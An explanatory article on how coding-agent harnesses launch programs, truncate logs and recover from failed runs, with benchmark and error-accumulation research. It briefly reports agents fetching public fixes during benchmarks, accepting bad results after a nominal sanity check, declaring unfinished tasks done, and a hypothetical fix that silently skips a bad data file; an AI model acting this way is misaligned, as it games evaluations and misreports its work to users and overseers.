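# How coding agents recover from failed runs, and what the software around the model contributes

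## What a coding agent and its harness are

A coding agent is software that carries out programming tasks by letting a language model operate a computer. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file, start a program or see whether the program worked. A second program, the harness, sends the model the task, carries out the actions specified in the model's replies, and sends back the results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), therefore defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The two are easy to confuse because companies sell them together. Claude Code, for instance, is a harness, and Claude Fable 5 is a model that can run inside it.

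The literature uses inconsistent names for the units of an agent's work. The smallest unit is the tool call, structured text in which the model names an available tool and fills in its arguments, such as the shell tool with the command `pytest -q`. A step is one reply from the model plus the results of its tool calls. A run is one execution of a program that the agent launches, such as a test suite or a build. An attempt is the agent's whole effort at one task, from the first prompt until it stops or hits a limit, and may contain many runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) both call an attempt a "trial". Liu and Han also use "run" for one pass over a whole benchmark, so the terms in their tables differ from those used here.

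A failed run is much less serious than a failed attempt. A run fails when the program crashes or ends by reporting an error, which is common even in attempts that end well, because a failing test is often how the agent locates the bug. An attempt fails when the task is not done at the end, whatever the programs reported along the way. In an example from the launch post of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an agent had to fit two peaks in a Raman spectrum, a graph of light intensity, from a file that listed wavelengths where such files usually list wavenumbers. It looked for the peaks at the usual wavenumber positions anyway. The fitting program finished normally but returned negative amplitudes and enormous peak widths, which the agent accepted after what it called a sanity check, so the attempt failed even though the run succeeded. An attempt can also produce a working repair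 even though a run fails. When Liu and Han tried DeepSeek's own command-line harness on 45 tasks, the harness itself exited with an error in six attempts, three of which had already produced a repair that passed.

### One step from end to end

Suppose an agent has edited some code and next needs to run the tests. The harness first assembles a prompt from its own instructions to the model (the system prompt), a description of each tool, any standing instructions the user keeps in the project, the task, and the history so far, meaning the model's earlier replies and their results. The model has no memory between calls, so anything the harness leaves out of the prompt is unavailable to it.

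The model answers with a tool call, which doesn't run anything by itself. Guo and colleagues stress that the call is only a proposal, which the harness must check and then pass on, repair or reject. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives an example in which the model requests `pytest -q`, the command that runs a Python project's tests. The harness checks the request against its permission rules and hands it to the operating system, which runs it as an ordinary process. In benchmark studies, that process runs inside a container, an isolated Linux environment that the agent can break without harming anything else.

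When the tests finish, the harness collects the program's output ("2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s") and its exit code, which is 1 here and would be 0 after a success. This text is the observation. The harness appends it to the history, so the next prompt is longer by one reply and one observation. The loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or text. Liu and Han set the limit at 300 steps.

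Since every request repeats the history, the total amount of text sent grows faster than the number of steps. Models read text in chunks called tokens, which are about 3.7 characters each in Liu and Han's bug reports. If the first request has P tokens, each step adds g tokens, and the harness never shortens the history, then request n has P + (n − 1)g tokens and an attempt of N steps sends NP + gN(N − 1)/2 tokens in total.

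### Three harnesses compared

mini-SWE-agent is close to the smallest harness that works. It offers the model a shell and nothing else, so to edit a file the model has to write a shell command that edits the file. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, puts its size at about 100 lines of Python, while Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, has about 9,000. Presumably one figure covers the central loop and the other the whole package. The harness trims a very long observation to its beginning and end, but it has no compaction, that is, no way of shortening the history as a whole. Once the history outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, the attempt is over.

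Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode are full products. Both add separate tools for reading and editing files, send long instructions, and compact the history automatically. Liu and Han measured the numbers below using a single model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 45 hard repair tasks.

| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | shell | shell; read, edit and write files | shell; read, edit and write files; find files; search text; fetch web pages; start a sub-agent |
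| When the history gets too long | the attempt ends | compaction | compaction |
| Harness's own text in each request (tokens) | 829 | 16,581 | 7,025 |
| Whole first request (tokens) | 1,382 | 17,134 | 7,579 |
| Average observation (characters) | 1,186 | 1,237 | 1,103 |
| Average steps per attempt | 80 | 88 | 55 |

The figures of 829, 16,581 and 7,025 tokens cover the system prompt, the tool descriptions and some wrapping. They exclude the task, though they are often given as the size of the first request. Liu and Han calculated them by subtracting the length of the bug report, which averages 554 tokens, from the length of the first request. Claude Code sends twenty times as much of this text as mini-SWE-agent does, but its pass rate is not consistently higher. The harnesses differ far more in the instructions they give the model about how to work than in how much of the machine's output they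 pass on, since observations are nearly the same length in all three.

The long opening matters less as an attempt gets longer. Liu and Han measured median growth of 937 tokens per step in Claude Code and 648 in mini-SWE-agent. By the formula above, the accumulated history outweighs the repeated opening after about 38 steps in Claude Code and after only 6 in mini-SWE-agent. The average attempt ran well past both points, so most of what the model reads by the end is the record of its own earlier steps, even in the harness with the longest instructions.

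### Where the terms come from

The loop that coding agents run is older than the terms now used to describe it. In 2022 the ReAct method had a model alternate written reasoning with actions and read the result of each action before choosing the next, and agents still work this way. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the agent that ships with Terminal-Bench as a ReAct-style loop that types keystrokes into a terminal. In 2024 the designers of SWE-agent changed the interface through which a model viewed and edited code, without changing the model, and got substantially better results on repair tasks. Guo and colleagues count this as the first empirical demonstration that the interface matters.

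Many papers called the surrounding software a scaffold, and some still do, but "harness" became the more common term during 2026. On 5 February, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) wrote in *My AI Adoption Journey* that he had started calling one of his habits "harness engineering", and that he did not know whether an accepted term existed. Each time an agent made a mistake, he added an instruction or a tool to keep it from repeating the mistake. OpenAI described its own practice under the same name, surveys of harnesses appeared in the spring, and by September Google had published a blog post titled *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*.

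Hashimoto uses "harness" for what a user adds to a finished product, whereas Liu and Han use it for the product itself. Birgitta Böckeler separates the two in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). She accepts the broad definition, everything in an agent except the model, but finds it too wide to be very useful, and draws three concentric rings with the model in the middle. The second ring is what the tool's maker builds, including the system prompt and code search tools. The outer ring is what the user adds, such as files of project conventions, code-checking programs, test suites, and scripts that run before a change is added to the codebase. Some of these steer the agent before it acts, and others report problems to it afterwards.

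Because of Böckeler's distinction, benchmark comparisons of harnesses are of limited use to a working programmer. Liu and Han gave Claude Code a fresh configuration directory for every attempt, so their results apply almost entirely to the maker's ring. A team that has spent months on the outer ring has a different harness from the one they measured.

"Harness" can also mean an evaluation harness, the software that runs a benchmark. It starts the containers, launches the agents and grades their results. The Terminal-Bench launch post uses "the harness" in this sense.

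### How the benchmarks grade an attempt

Much of the evidence on harnesses comes from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and neither scores an agent on what it claims at the end. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

SWE-bench, from 2023, draws its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen: tests that fail on the old code and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The attempt fails if any test in either set fails. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks.

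The real fixes are public, so the grader also has to keep the agent away from them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cuts off the network and deletes any project history later than the issue. In Liu and Han's early experiments, where the network was open, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, and the researchers discarded those results.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, including building a Linux kernel, training a model and configuring a server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution that proves the task is possible. The tests check the state the agent leaves the container in. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, scoring is all or nothing, and public leaderboard results average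 five passes over the tasks.

When a test is wrong, a fault in the task can look like a failure of the agent. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported in May that 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had needed fixing. One task required a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its test checked for the output of a different database system. The corrections raised the score of Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 by 12.1%, with no change to the agent or the model. The maintainers have since replaced the task set, and version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Terminal-Bench scores are therefore hard to interpret without a version number.

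SWE-bench Verified has aged worse, and OpenAI, the company behind it, gave it up on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is bad tests. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 tries, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless it happens to use the same name. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, still well above the error rate of 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

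The second reason was memorization. OpenAI had a model probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the tasks, and in some cases all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the issue. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Liu and Han's later results fit this picture. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code without network access, passed 422 of the 447 tasks in their larger set and 36 of the 45 hardest, for a total of 458. If 82 of the original 500 tasks are defective, only 418 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 40 that the auditors judged extremely difficult or impossible. Either the auditors were too pessimistic or the model knew things that the tasks did not tell it, so we can no longer tell from a high score whether a model relied on skill or recall.

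Memorized fixes probably distort comparisons between harnesses less, because the same model has the same memories in both. They may still hide differences in how well the harnesses support recovery, since a model that remembers a fix has little need of error messages to find it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken.

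## How an agent launches a program, reads the failure and tries again

To get a program working, an agent launches it, waits, finds out that it has ended, reads the exit code and the log, diagnoses the failure, changes something, launches it again and compares the results. In most coding agents the model directs this cycle, but the harness limits how long a command may run and how much of its output the model receives. These limits matter far more for an hour-long run than for a three-second test.

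In an invented example that illustrates the stages below, an agent has to get a training script, `train.py`, to finish. The script trains a model to sort texts into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9. It reads its data from 40 files and takes 50 minutes to run. In the ninth file, somebody numbered the categories 1 to 10 instead. After ten minutes, the part that loads the data reaches this file and stops with an error. The main part waits another minute for data that never comes, still printing status messages, and then crashes too. The log now has 5,600 lines, and the bad file's name appears only on line 5,100.

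### Launching the run

The model launches the script with `python train.py > train.log 2>&1`, which sends normal output and error messages to `train.log`. The model also marks the command as a background task, so the harness returns a task number straight away and the agent can do other work while the script runs.

Harnesses differ in what carries over from one command to the next. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, written for developers who build their own harness, describes a single shell process that keeps running, so environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) remain available to the next command. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code starts a new process for every command, and the variables are lost each time. Docker's *Shell Tool* also gives each call a fresh shell.

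A correct repair can fail if each command runs in a new shell. If the model sets an environment variable in one command and relaunches the script in the next, the script starts without the variable and fails exactly as before. The model may then abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Waiting for the end

The agent waits until a foreground command ends or times out. Docker's default timeout is 30 seconds. Claude Code's is two minutes, and the model can set it as high as ten. When a command times out, Claude Code normally lets it continue in the background and gives the model a task number and the path of the output file. The example script crashes after 11 minutes, so it would move to the background even with the longest timeout.

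Codex, OpenAI's harness, returns control much sooner. By default it waits ten seconds, according to an OpenAI engineer's commit message from November 2025, preserved in *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex. The call returns earlier if the command finishes first, as the short file listings and edits that make up most of an agent's commands usually do. OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool* gives the same default for another agent. If the command is still running after the wait, the model has to poll, meaning that it repeatedly checks for new output. In Codex, one such request can wait up to five minutes by default, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*.

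Every poll is a step that sends the whole history to the model again. Checking on the example script every ten seconds would take 66 steps before the crash, whereas five-minute waits would take three.

Some harnesses can report events instead. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* includes a call that waits for a job to finish and then returns its exit code and output. With Claude Code's Monitor tool, the model writes a small script to watch for events, and the harness passes each line the script prints to the model. A script that prints only lines containing `Error` would deliver line 5,100 at minute ten, a minute before the crash. The model would first have to raise the script's time limit, which is five minutes by default and 30 at most.

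### Crashed, hung or slow

A crashed run has ended, usually with an exit code other than 0. A hung run hasn't ended but will never make further progress, for instance because two of its parts are waiting for each other. A slow run is still making progress and only needs more time.

An ordinary timeout measures only elapsed time, so it cannot distinguish a hung run from a slow one. Gemini CLI, Google's harness, also has a setting called `inactivityTimeout`, listed in Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, which sets how many seconds to wait for output before killing the process. This catches a silent hang, but it also kills healthy runs that rarely print anything, including any run that writes its output to a file. It would miss the last minute of the example, when the script is stuck but prints constantly.

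The model can better judge whether a run is slow or hung, because it can work out from the code what progress looks like in this program. If the step counter in the log has moved between two checks a minute apart, the run is slow. If it hasn't, the run may be hung, or the log may be out of date because Python writes to files in blocks, which can delay the newest lines.

Exit codes can mislead too. When the model shortens the output with `python train.py | tail -n 50`, the shell by default reports the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even if the training failed. A harmless result can also be reported as a failure. The command `pgrep` looks for a running process and exits with 1 if it finds none. Claude Code treats a 1 from `grep` or `diff` as harmless but a 1 from `pgrep` as a failure, so a model that checks on its training run can get an apparent error when the run has ended.

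Sometimes the cause of a failure is outside the program. On Linux, a user can cap the total memory used by the commands in a Claude Code session. If they exceed it, the operating system kills one of them, and Anthropic warns that "nothing in its result names the cap". The model is then left with a dead process and no error message in the log. It might spend several runs shrinking the training job even though a different command was using the memory.

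A run can also be lost when the session that started it ends. In Claude Code, a command launched by a foreground subagent (a second agent that takes on part of the work) stops when the subagent finishes. OpenClaw keeps its long-running tasks in memory, so it presumably loses track of them when it restarts. In such cases the log breaks off, much as it would after a crash. As a simple precaution, the launch command can write the exit code to a file when the script ends. If a later session finds neither a process nor an exit code, something probably killed the whole session from outside.

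### Reading the log

After the run ends, the part of the log the model receives determines what it can diagnose. The example figures in the table are based on an assumed 80 characters per line and 3.7 characters per token.

| What the model receives | Size in tokens | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log | 121,000 | The line about the bad file, among 5,599 others |
| The first 200 lines | 4,300 | Settings, library versions and early progress; no sign of a crash |
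| The last 200 lines | 4,300 | Status messages, then `RuntimeError: no batch received for 60 s` |
| All lines containing `Error` | under 100 | `ValueError: label 10 outside 0-9 in part_09.csv`, then the `RuntimeError` |

The start of the log is useless here, and the end is misleading because it makes slow data loading look like the cause. The whole log contains the answer, but the harness would resend all 121,000 tokens with every later request. Searching the log works best, though it depends on the right search term. If the progress lines contain `train_error=0.31`, a case-insensitive search for `error` returns nearly the whole file.

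*LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) compared such extracts on 35 real failures from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically. Three models each received one version of a log and had to name the cause without tools. They scored 0.353 on average with the whole log, 0.614 with the last 200 lines, and 0.639 with a search for typical failure patterns plus the surrounding lines. The whole log did badly partly because the longest logs overloaded the models, which then gave no diagnosis. Search results sometimes overloaded them too. One log of 10,000 lines still came to 359,000 tokens after the search because its routine messages were full of words like "error" and "failed". A simple rule scored 0.666 by using the search result when it was at most 120,000 tokens and the last 200 lines when it was longer.

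Most of these differences vanished when Oin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools to search and read the original log. Sonnet scored between 0.688 and 0.749 with every starting extract, and 35 cases are too few to rank methods that close together. It made 2.6 tool calls per log when it started from the most aggressively shortened extract, but only 0.7 when it started from the last 200 lines. The exact scores are uncertain because Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the reference diagnoses and only Oin checked them, but the gap between the two experiments is large. Whether the model can go back to the full log seems to matter more than which extract the harness shows first.

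Claude Code does not always allow that. When a command succeeds, the model gets up to about 30,000 characters of output. If the output is longer, the model gets a short preview and the path of a file that holds the rest. When a command fails, the model gets about 10,000 characters, taken from the beginning and the end, and Anthropic states that there is no file path. The limit is therefore lower for failed commands, whose output the model most needs to read. If the example script had printed to the screen and crashed within the timeout, the model would have seen about 125 of the 5,600 lines, not including line 5,100, and would have had to run the script again to find out more. Sending the output to `train.log` avoids this. The file is too large for Claude Code's reading tool to return whole by default, but the tool's error message suggests reading a portion or searching for specific content.

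Other harnesses shorten output differently. OpenAI's sample settings for Codex limit each tool output to 12,000 tokens. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined seven software libraries for building agents. One library keeps only the first 500 characters of tool output in one part of its code, so the model in the example would see nothing beyond the settings. Another removes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters, and three don't cut output at all, so the context window is the only limit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that kept all output until its designers found that a single test suite could add 30,000 tokens. It now keeps a summary, usually under 100 tokens, moves long output to a file, and refers the model to that file.

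Models usually respond sensibly when they notice that output has been truncated. *TurnCost* (2026) analyzed 600 attempts with SWE-agent, which has a generous limit of 100,000 characters. Only 0.92% of the observations carried a truncation notice, but 367 of the 600 attempts had at least one. No agent responded by repeating the identical command. When the notice suggested a remedy, such as searching with `grep -n`, the model's next action was a narrower query 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the notice only reported that text was missing. Only 50 notices lacked a suggestion, and they may have followed different kinds of commands, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

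*Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) studied tools that return lists of files, issues or code snippets in portions, and found that in real use agents never requested the second portion. For logs, this is a reason to give the model a search tool and a hint, since it probably wouldn't request "page 2 of 12".

It is still unknown whether the exact size of the output limit affects an agent's success. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tried limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 tasks. An earlier version of the paper concluded from unchanged costs that truncation made no difference. The researchers have since withdrawn that conclusion because they had stored only the first 2,000 characters of each output and could not tell whether any output had reached the limit.

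### From diagnosis to relaunch

The harness contributes little to the diagnosis. The model reads the observation and proposes a cause, which it can test before changing any code. In an example from UT Austin's slides, a search page returns outdated results, and the suspected cause is the cache, a store of earlier answers. A normal request returns version 41 of a record, while the same request with the cache switched off returns version 42, the current one. The test could have refuted the diagnosis and did not, but according to the slides, that is not proof.

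Such tests save the most time when runs are long. Suppose the model saw only the last 200 lines of the training log, concluded that loading was slow, and raised the waiting limit from one minute to ten. The next run would take 20 minutes to fail in the same way. Loading the 40 files one by one without training on them might take seconds and would stop at the ninth file. Similarly, in another of UT Austin's examples, the agent runs only the tests that concern the bug before it runs the full suite.

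The model then changes the code, and harness makers try to influence this step through instructions. The default Codex prompt in OpenAI's *Model guidance* tells the model to fix the root cause, not only a symptom, and forbids code that catches every error and continues silently. In the example, a model could make the script skip any file it cannot load, although correcting the numbering in the ninth file takes hardly more work. If it skipped the file, the script would finish with exit code 0 after training on 39 files instead of 40, and the omission might go unnoticed.

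Before relaunching, the model has to consider what the failed run left behind. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work through a command line, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note that a lasting workspace lets an agent build on earlier steps but can also carry earlier errors forward. For example, a training script may have saved a partly trained model that the next run picks up. Running the same launch command again would also overwrite `train.log` and erase the evidence from the first failure, so giving each run its own log is safer.

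The relaunch may then run into a time limit that the crash had hidden. When Claude Code works unattended, it stops a background command after 30 minutes unless the model has asked for more time, up to two hours. The repaired script needs 50 minutes, so without a longer limit it would get past the ninth file but be stopped at 30 minutes, this time with a notice that names the time limit. If the model mistook this for another crash, it would look for a bug that doesn't exist.

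To compare two failed runs, the model needs to know what error each one produced and where. The same error at the same point suggests that the change had no effect or never reached the program, as with the lost environment variable. A new error later in the run often means that the first repair worked and exposed a second problem.

### When the harness directs the loop

So far the model has decided when to run something and whether to look at the result. In Vibepad, an app-building agent from the team behind the programming language Dart, the harness handles part of this. The model still chooses its edits and tool calls, but when it has changed code and presents a final answer, the harness runs a fixed series of checks before accepting it. The harness makes sure that the libraries the app needs are in place, then checks the code with the analyzer, a program that finds errors in code without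 running it. If the analyzer reports no serious problems, the harness loads the change into a live preview of the app and watches for errors there.

If a check fails, the harness writes a repair prompt that describes the problem and gives the model another turn. Errors from the analyzer, the compiler and the running app all count toward one limit, `maxRepairAttempts`, after which the harness declares the whole attempt a failure. The harness also numbers the code changes, which helps it match each analyzer report to the edit it concerns.

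With this design, the model cannot skip checking its work or declare success after only rereading it, but the checks find only what the designers planned for. Vibepad checks the running app for errors as soon as the preview has loaded and again one second later. That is long enough for a faulty screen layout to show up, but the checks can miss an error that appears only when the user presses a button, and would certainly miss a crash after 11 minutes. The harness also sets no time limit on the compiler, so if the compiler hung, the attempt would stall with no error to put into a repair prompt.

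### Automated experiments

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, which lets a coding agent improve the training of a small language model by trial and error. The agent edits one file, `train.py`, runs it and reads the result. The model directs the loop but follows a procedure that a person wrote in a text file called `program.md`.

gu-log's *How Karpathy's Autoresearch Actually Works* (2026) and *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of reader's notes, give matching accounts of the rules for crashes. The file tells the agent to expect some experiments to run out of memory, produce invalid numbers or break the script outright. After a crash the agent reads the log and tries to fix the problem if it is simple. If a few tries don't help, or the idea itself is unsound, it records the crash and moves on to the next idea. It is never to stop and ask a human. When a run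 improves the result, the agent saves the change in git, the version control system, and when a run makes it worse, the agent restores the previous version. A separate table lists every experiment, including the crashes, so failures leave a record without leaving any trace in the code.

An autoresearch agent can abandon a crashed experiment and lose only one idea out of hundreds, whereas the agent in the earlier example has to get one particular script to finish. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. Fewer than 3% of the experiments led to a lasting change.

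The code also stops each run after five minutes. This keeps the results comparable, and the agent never has to decide how long to wait for a slow run, but problems that take longer to appear remain hidden. An agent working under this limit would never have reached the ninth data file. Only 576 five-minute runs fit into two days one after another, fewer than the 700 reported. Many of the 700 may have crashed early, some may have run side by side, or the limit may have been different in that experiment.

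Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar cycle on an open research problem, how to train a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one. They report that their agents outperformed human researchers.

An experiment loop can also go wrong without crashing. O'Reilly published one user's account of an overnight autoresearch session in which something outside the loop kept changing the file the agent was editing. The runs finished and produced plausible numbers, so none of the crash rules applied, but the agent was drawing conclusions about code it had not written. Comparing the file with the last saved version before each launch would have exposed the problem.

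## Why a language model without feedback fails on long software tasks

When people claim that a language model cannot finish a long software task alone, "alone" can mean two things. It can mean that the model writes a single answer and nothing runs before that answer is graded. It can also mean that the model works in a minimal loop with a shell, as in mini-SWE-agent, and lacks only the additional tools, longer instructions and history management of a full product.

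The claim holds for a single answer, but it is open to dispute for the minimal loop, where the model can already run programs and read their output. Claude Code puts far more software around the model, yet it did not consistently pass more tasks than mini-SWE-agent in Liu and Han's tests.

The argument against the single answer has four premises:

1. The model cannot observe the state of the machine.
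2. Some errors are impossible to foresee from the code.
3. Errors accumulate over the steps of a long task.
4. A model's criticism of its own work is unreliable without outside evidence.

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot observe the machine or foresee some errors. In the earlier example, a model that reads only `train.py` might guess that a data file could be malformed and add a check, but it could not know that the ninth of 40 files numbers its categories from 1 to 10. Better reasoning would not help, because that fact is not in the text. Neither is the version of an installed library or the amount of free memory.

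These limits apply to any model, however capable. The rate at which errors accumulate and a model's ability to criticize its own work have to be measured, and both can change from one generation of models to the next.

### The arithmetic of accumulating errors

Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, and that the agent corrects an error with probability r. A step then leaves a lasting error with probability e(1 − r), and an attempt of n steps avoids all lasting errors with probability

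(1 − e(1 − r))^n.

With e = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Share of errors corrected (r) | Lasting errors per step | Success over 50 steps | Steps until success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.25% | 88% | 277 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider the case without correction, where a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability p^t. They point out that once p is high, a small further increase greatly lengthens the tasks the model can finish. Better correction has the same effect, because success depends only on e(1 − r), where e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the chance of correcting it. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.95 helps as much as using a model that makes a quarter as many errors.

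However, an agent can repair only the errors it notices, so r cannot exceed the share of errors that leave a visible trace. If a fifth of errors cause no failing test, error message or odd result, r is at most 0.8, and success over 50 steps is at most 61%. Real agents may do worse. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from 56.8% of later errors, a rate that would give 34% success over 50 steps.

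The formula is also crude because it assumes that any uncorrected error makes the task fail, that corrections take no extra work, and that steps are independent and equally difficult.

### Whether the failure rate stays constant

If the steps of a task are independent and equally difficult, the chance of a lasting error is the same at each step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very similar model for data from METR, a research organization that measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. In this model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work, so it has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

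Ord found that this fit the data reasonably well. He took it as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. I don't think the conclusion about recovery follows. The formula gives a constant half-life for any fixed r, so we can infer only the product e(1 − r) from a half-life. An agent that makes many mistakes but corrects nearly all of them can have the same half-life as one that makes few and corrects none.

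The fit was also imperfect. Under a constant failure rate, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve had fit METR's data better, and for every model it implied a failure rate that fell as the task went on. If so, an agent that gets through the beginning of a long task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

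Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and that the failure rate within each task is constant. Average success drops from 75% to 62% between 10-minute and 20-minute tasks, but only from 47% to 44% between 100-minute and 200-minute tasks. The failure rate appears to fall because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

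Repeated attempts at the same tasks offer a better test. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, two attempts at a 10-minute task will both succeed as often as one attempt at a 20-minute task. Both attempts will succeed less often than that if the rate falls during the task, and more often if it rises. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, both attempts succeeded often enough to suggest a rising rate. The same pattern would appear if difficulty for an AI grew faster than the time a human needs. METR's data cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not include versions of the same task at different lengths.

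*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length within each kind of task, though the tasks concerned business decisions, not programming. Over 10,664 attempts, geometric decay, which the formula predicts, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then dropped sharply. The formula is therefore a decent first approximation, but I would not use it to predict success on tasks much longer than those tested.

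### Errors that cause further errors

Steps are not independent if one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

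The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a controlled mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem. But the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which reason in writing before they answer, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) narrows the finding. Models that only had to add 1 to a counter each turn held up where the running sum fails, so the decay depends on how hard each step is. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a related problem in small models, which tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed.

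Removing errors from the history helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where nothing existed outside the history, but a coding agent's errors also remain in its files. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan, then had another model take over. Rewriting the history to show the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in the plan, lowered the new model's accuracy on the next few entries from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the error raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without content.

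Errors often went unnoticed in the same experiment. Agents declared 1,074 of the 1,350 original attempts finished, but in 393 of those, the plan still contained a wrong value that the environment had confirmed with a success message.

### Self-criticism without outside evidence

A model that cannot run code can still reread its answer and look for mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this made answers worse. On 200 school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-criticism and to 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. GPT-4's initial accuracy was so high that spoiling one correct answer in 20 would outweigh fixing every wrong one.

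Those models are now old, and the result no longer holds in general. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found the largest gains on logic puzzles in which the model has to find values that make a formula true. When the models reviewed their answers to these puzzles, they corrected about two thirds of the errors and made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. The gains were smaller on harder reasoning and knowledge questions. On one set of multiple-choice questions, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

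The logic puzzles are easy to check because the whole formula is in the prompt. Stav and colleagues did not test code, but some programming errors are similarly easy to check, such as a call with the wrong number of arguments when the function's definition is also in view. Others, like the misnumbered data file, cannot be found by rereading.

It is unclear whether self-criticism improves as models do. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the strongest of three models corrected the smallest share of its own errors, 17%, perhaps because the few errors that strong models make are deeper. If so, the problem could get worse with better models, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, notes. But the strongest model made only 30 errors, so 17% is only about five corrections. In Stav and colleagues' logic puzzles, the strongest model corrected all its remaining errors.

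### Twenty requests on the same repository

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) is the most direct test of how errors accumulate in software. Cuadron and Gupta turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. An agent running in mini-SWE-agent receives each request in a new conversation and continues from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests grade its work on every request, but the agent never learns the results. Ten models made eight attempts at each chain.

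On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Completion means that the final repository passes all the hidden tests. When every request also had to succeed immediately and no working test could ever break, the agents completed 39% of chains.

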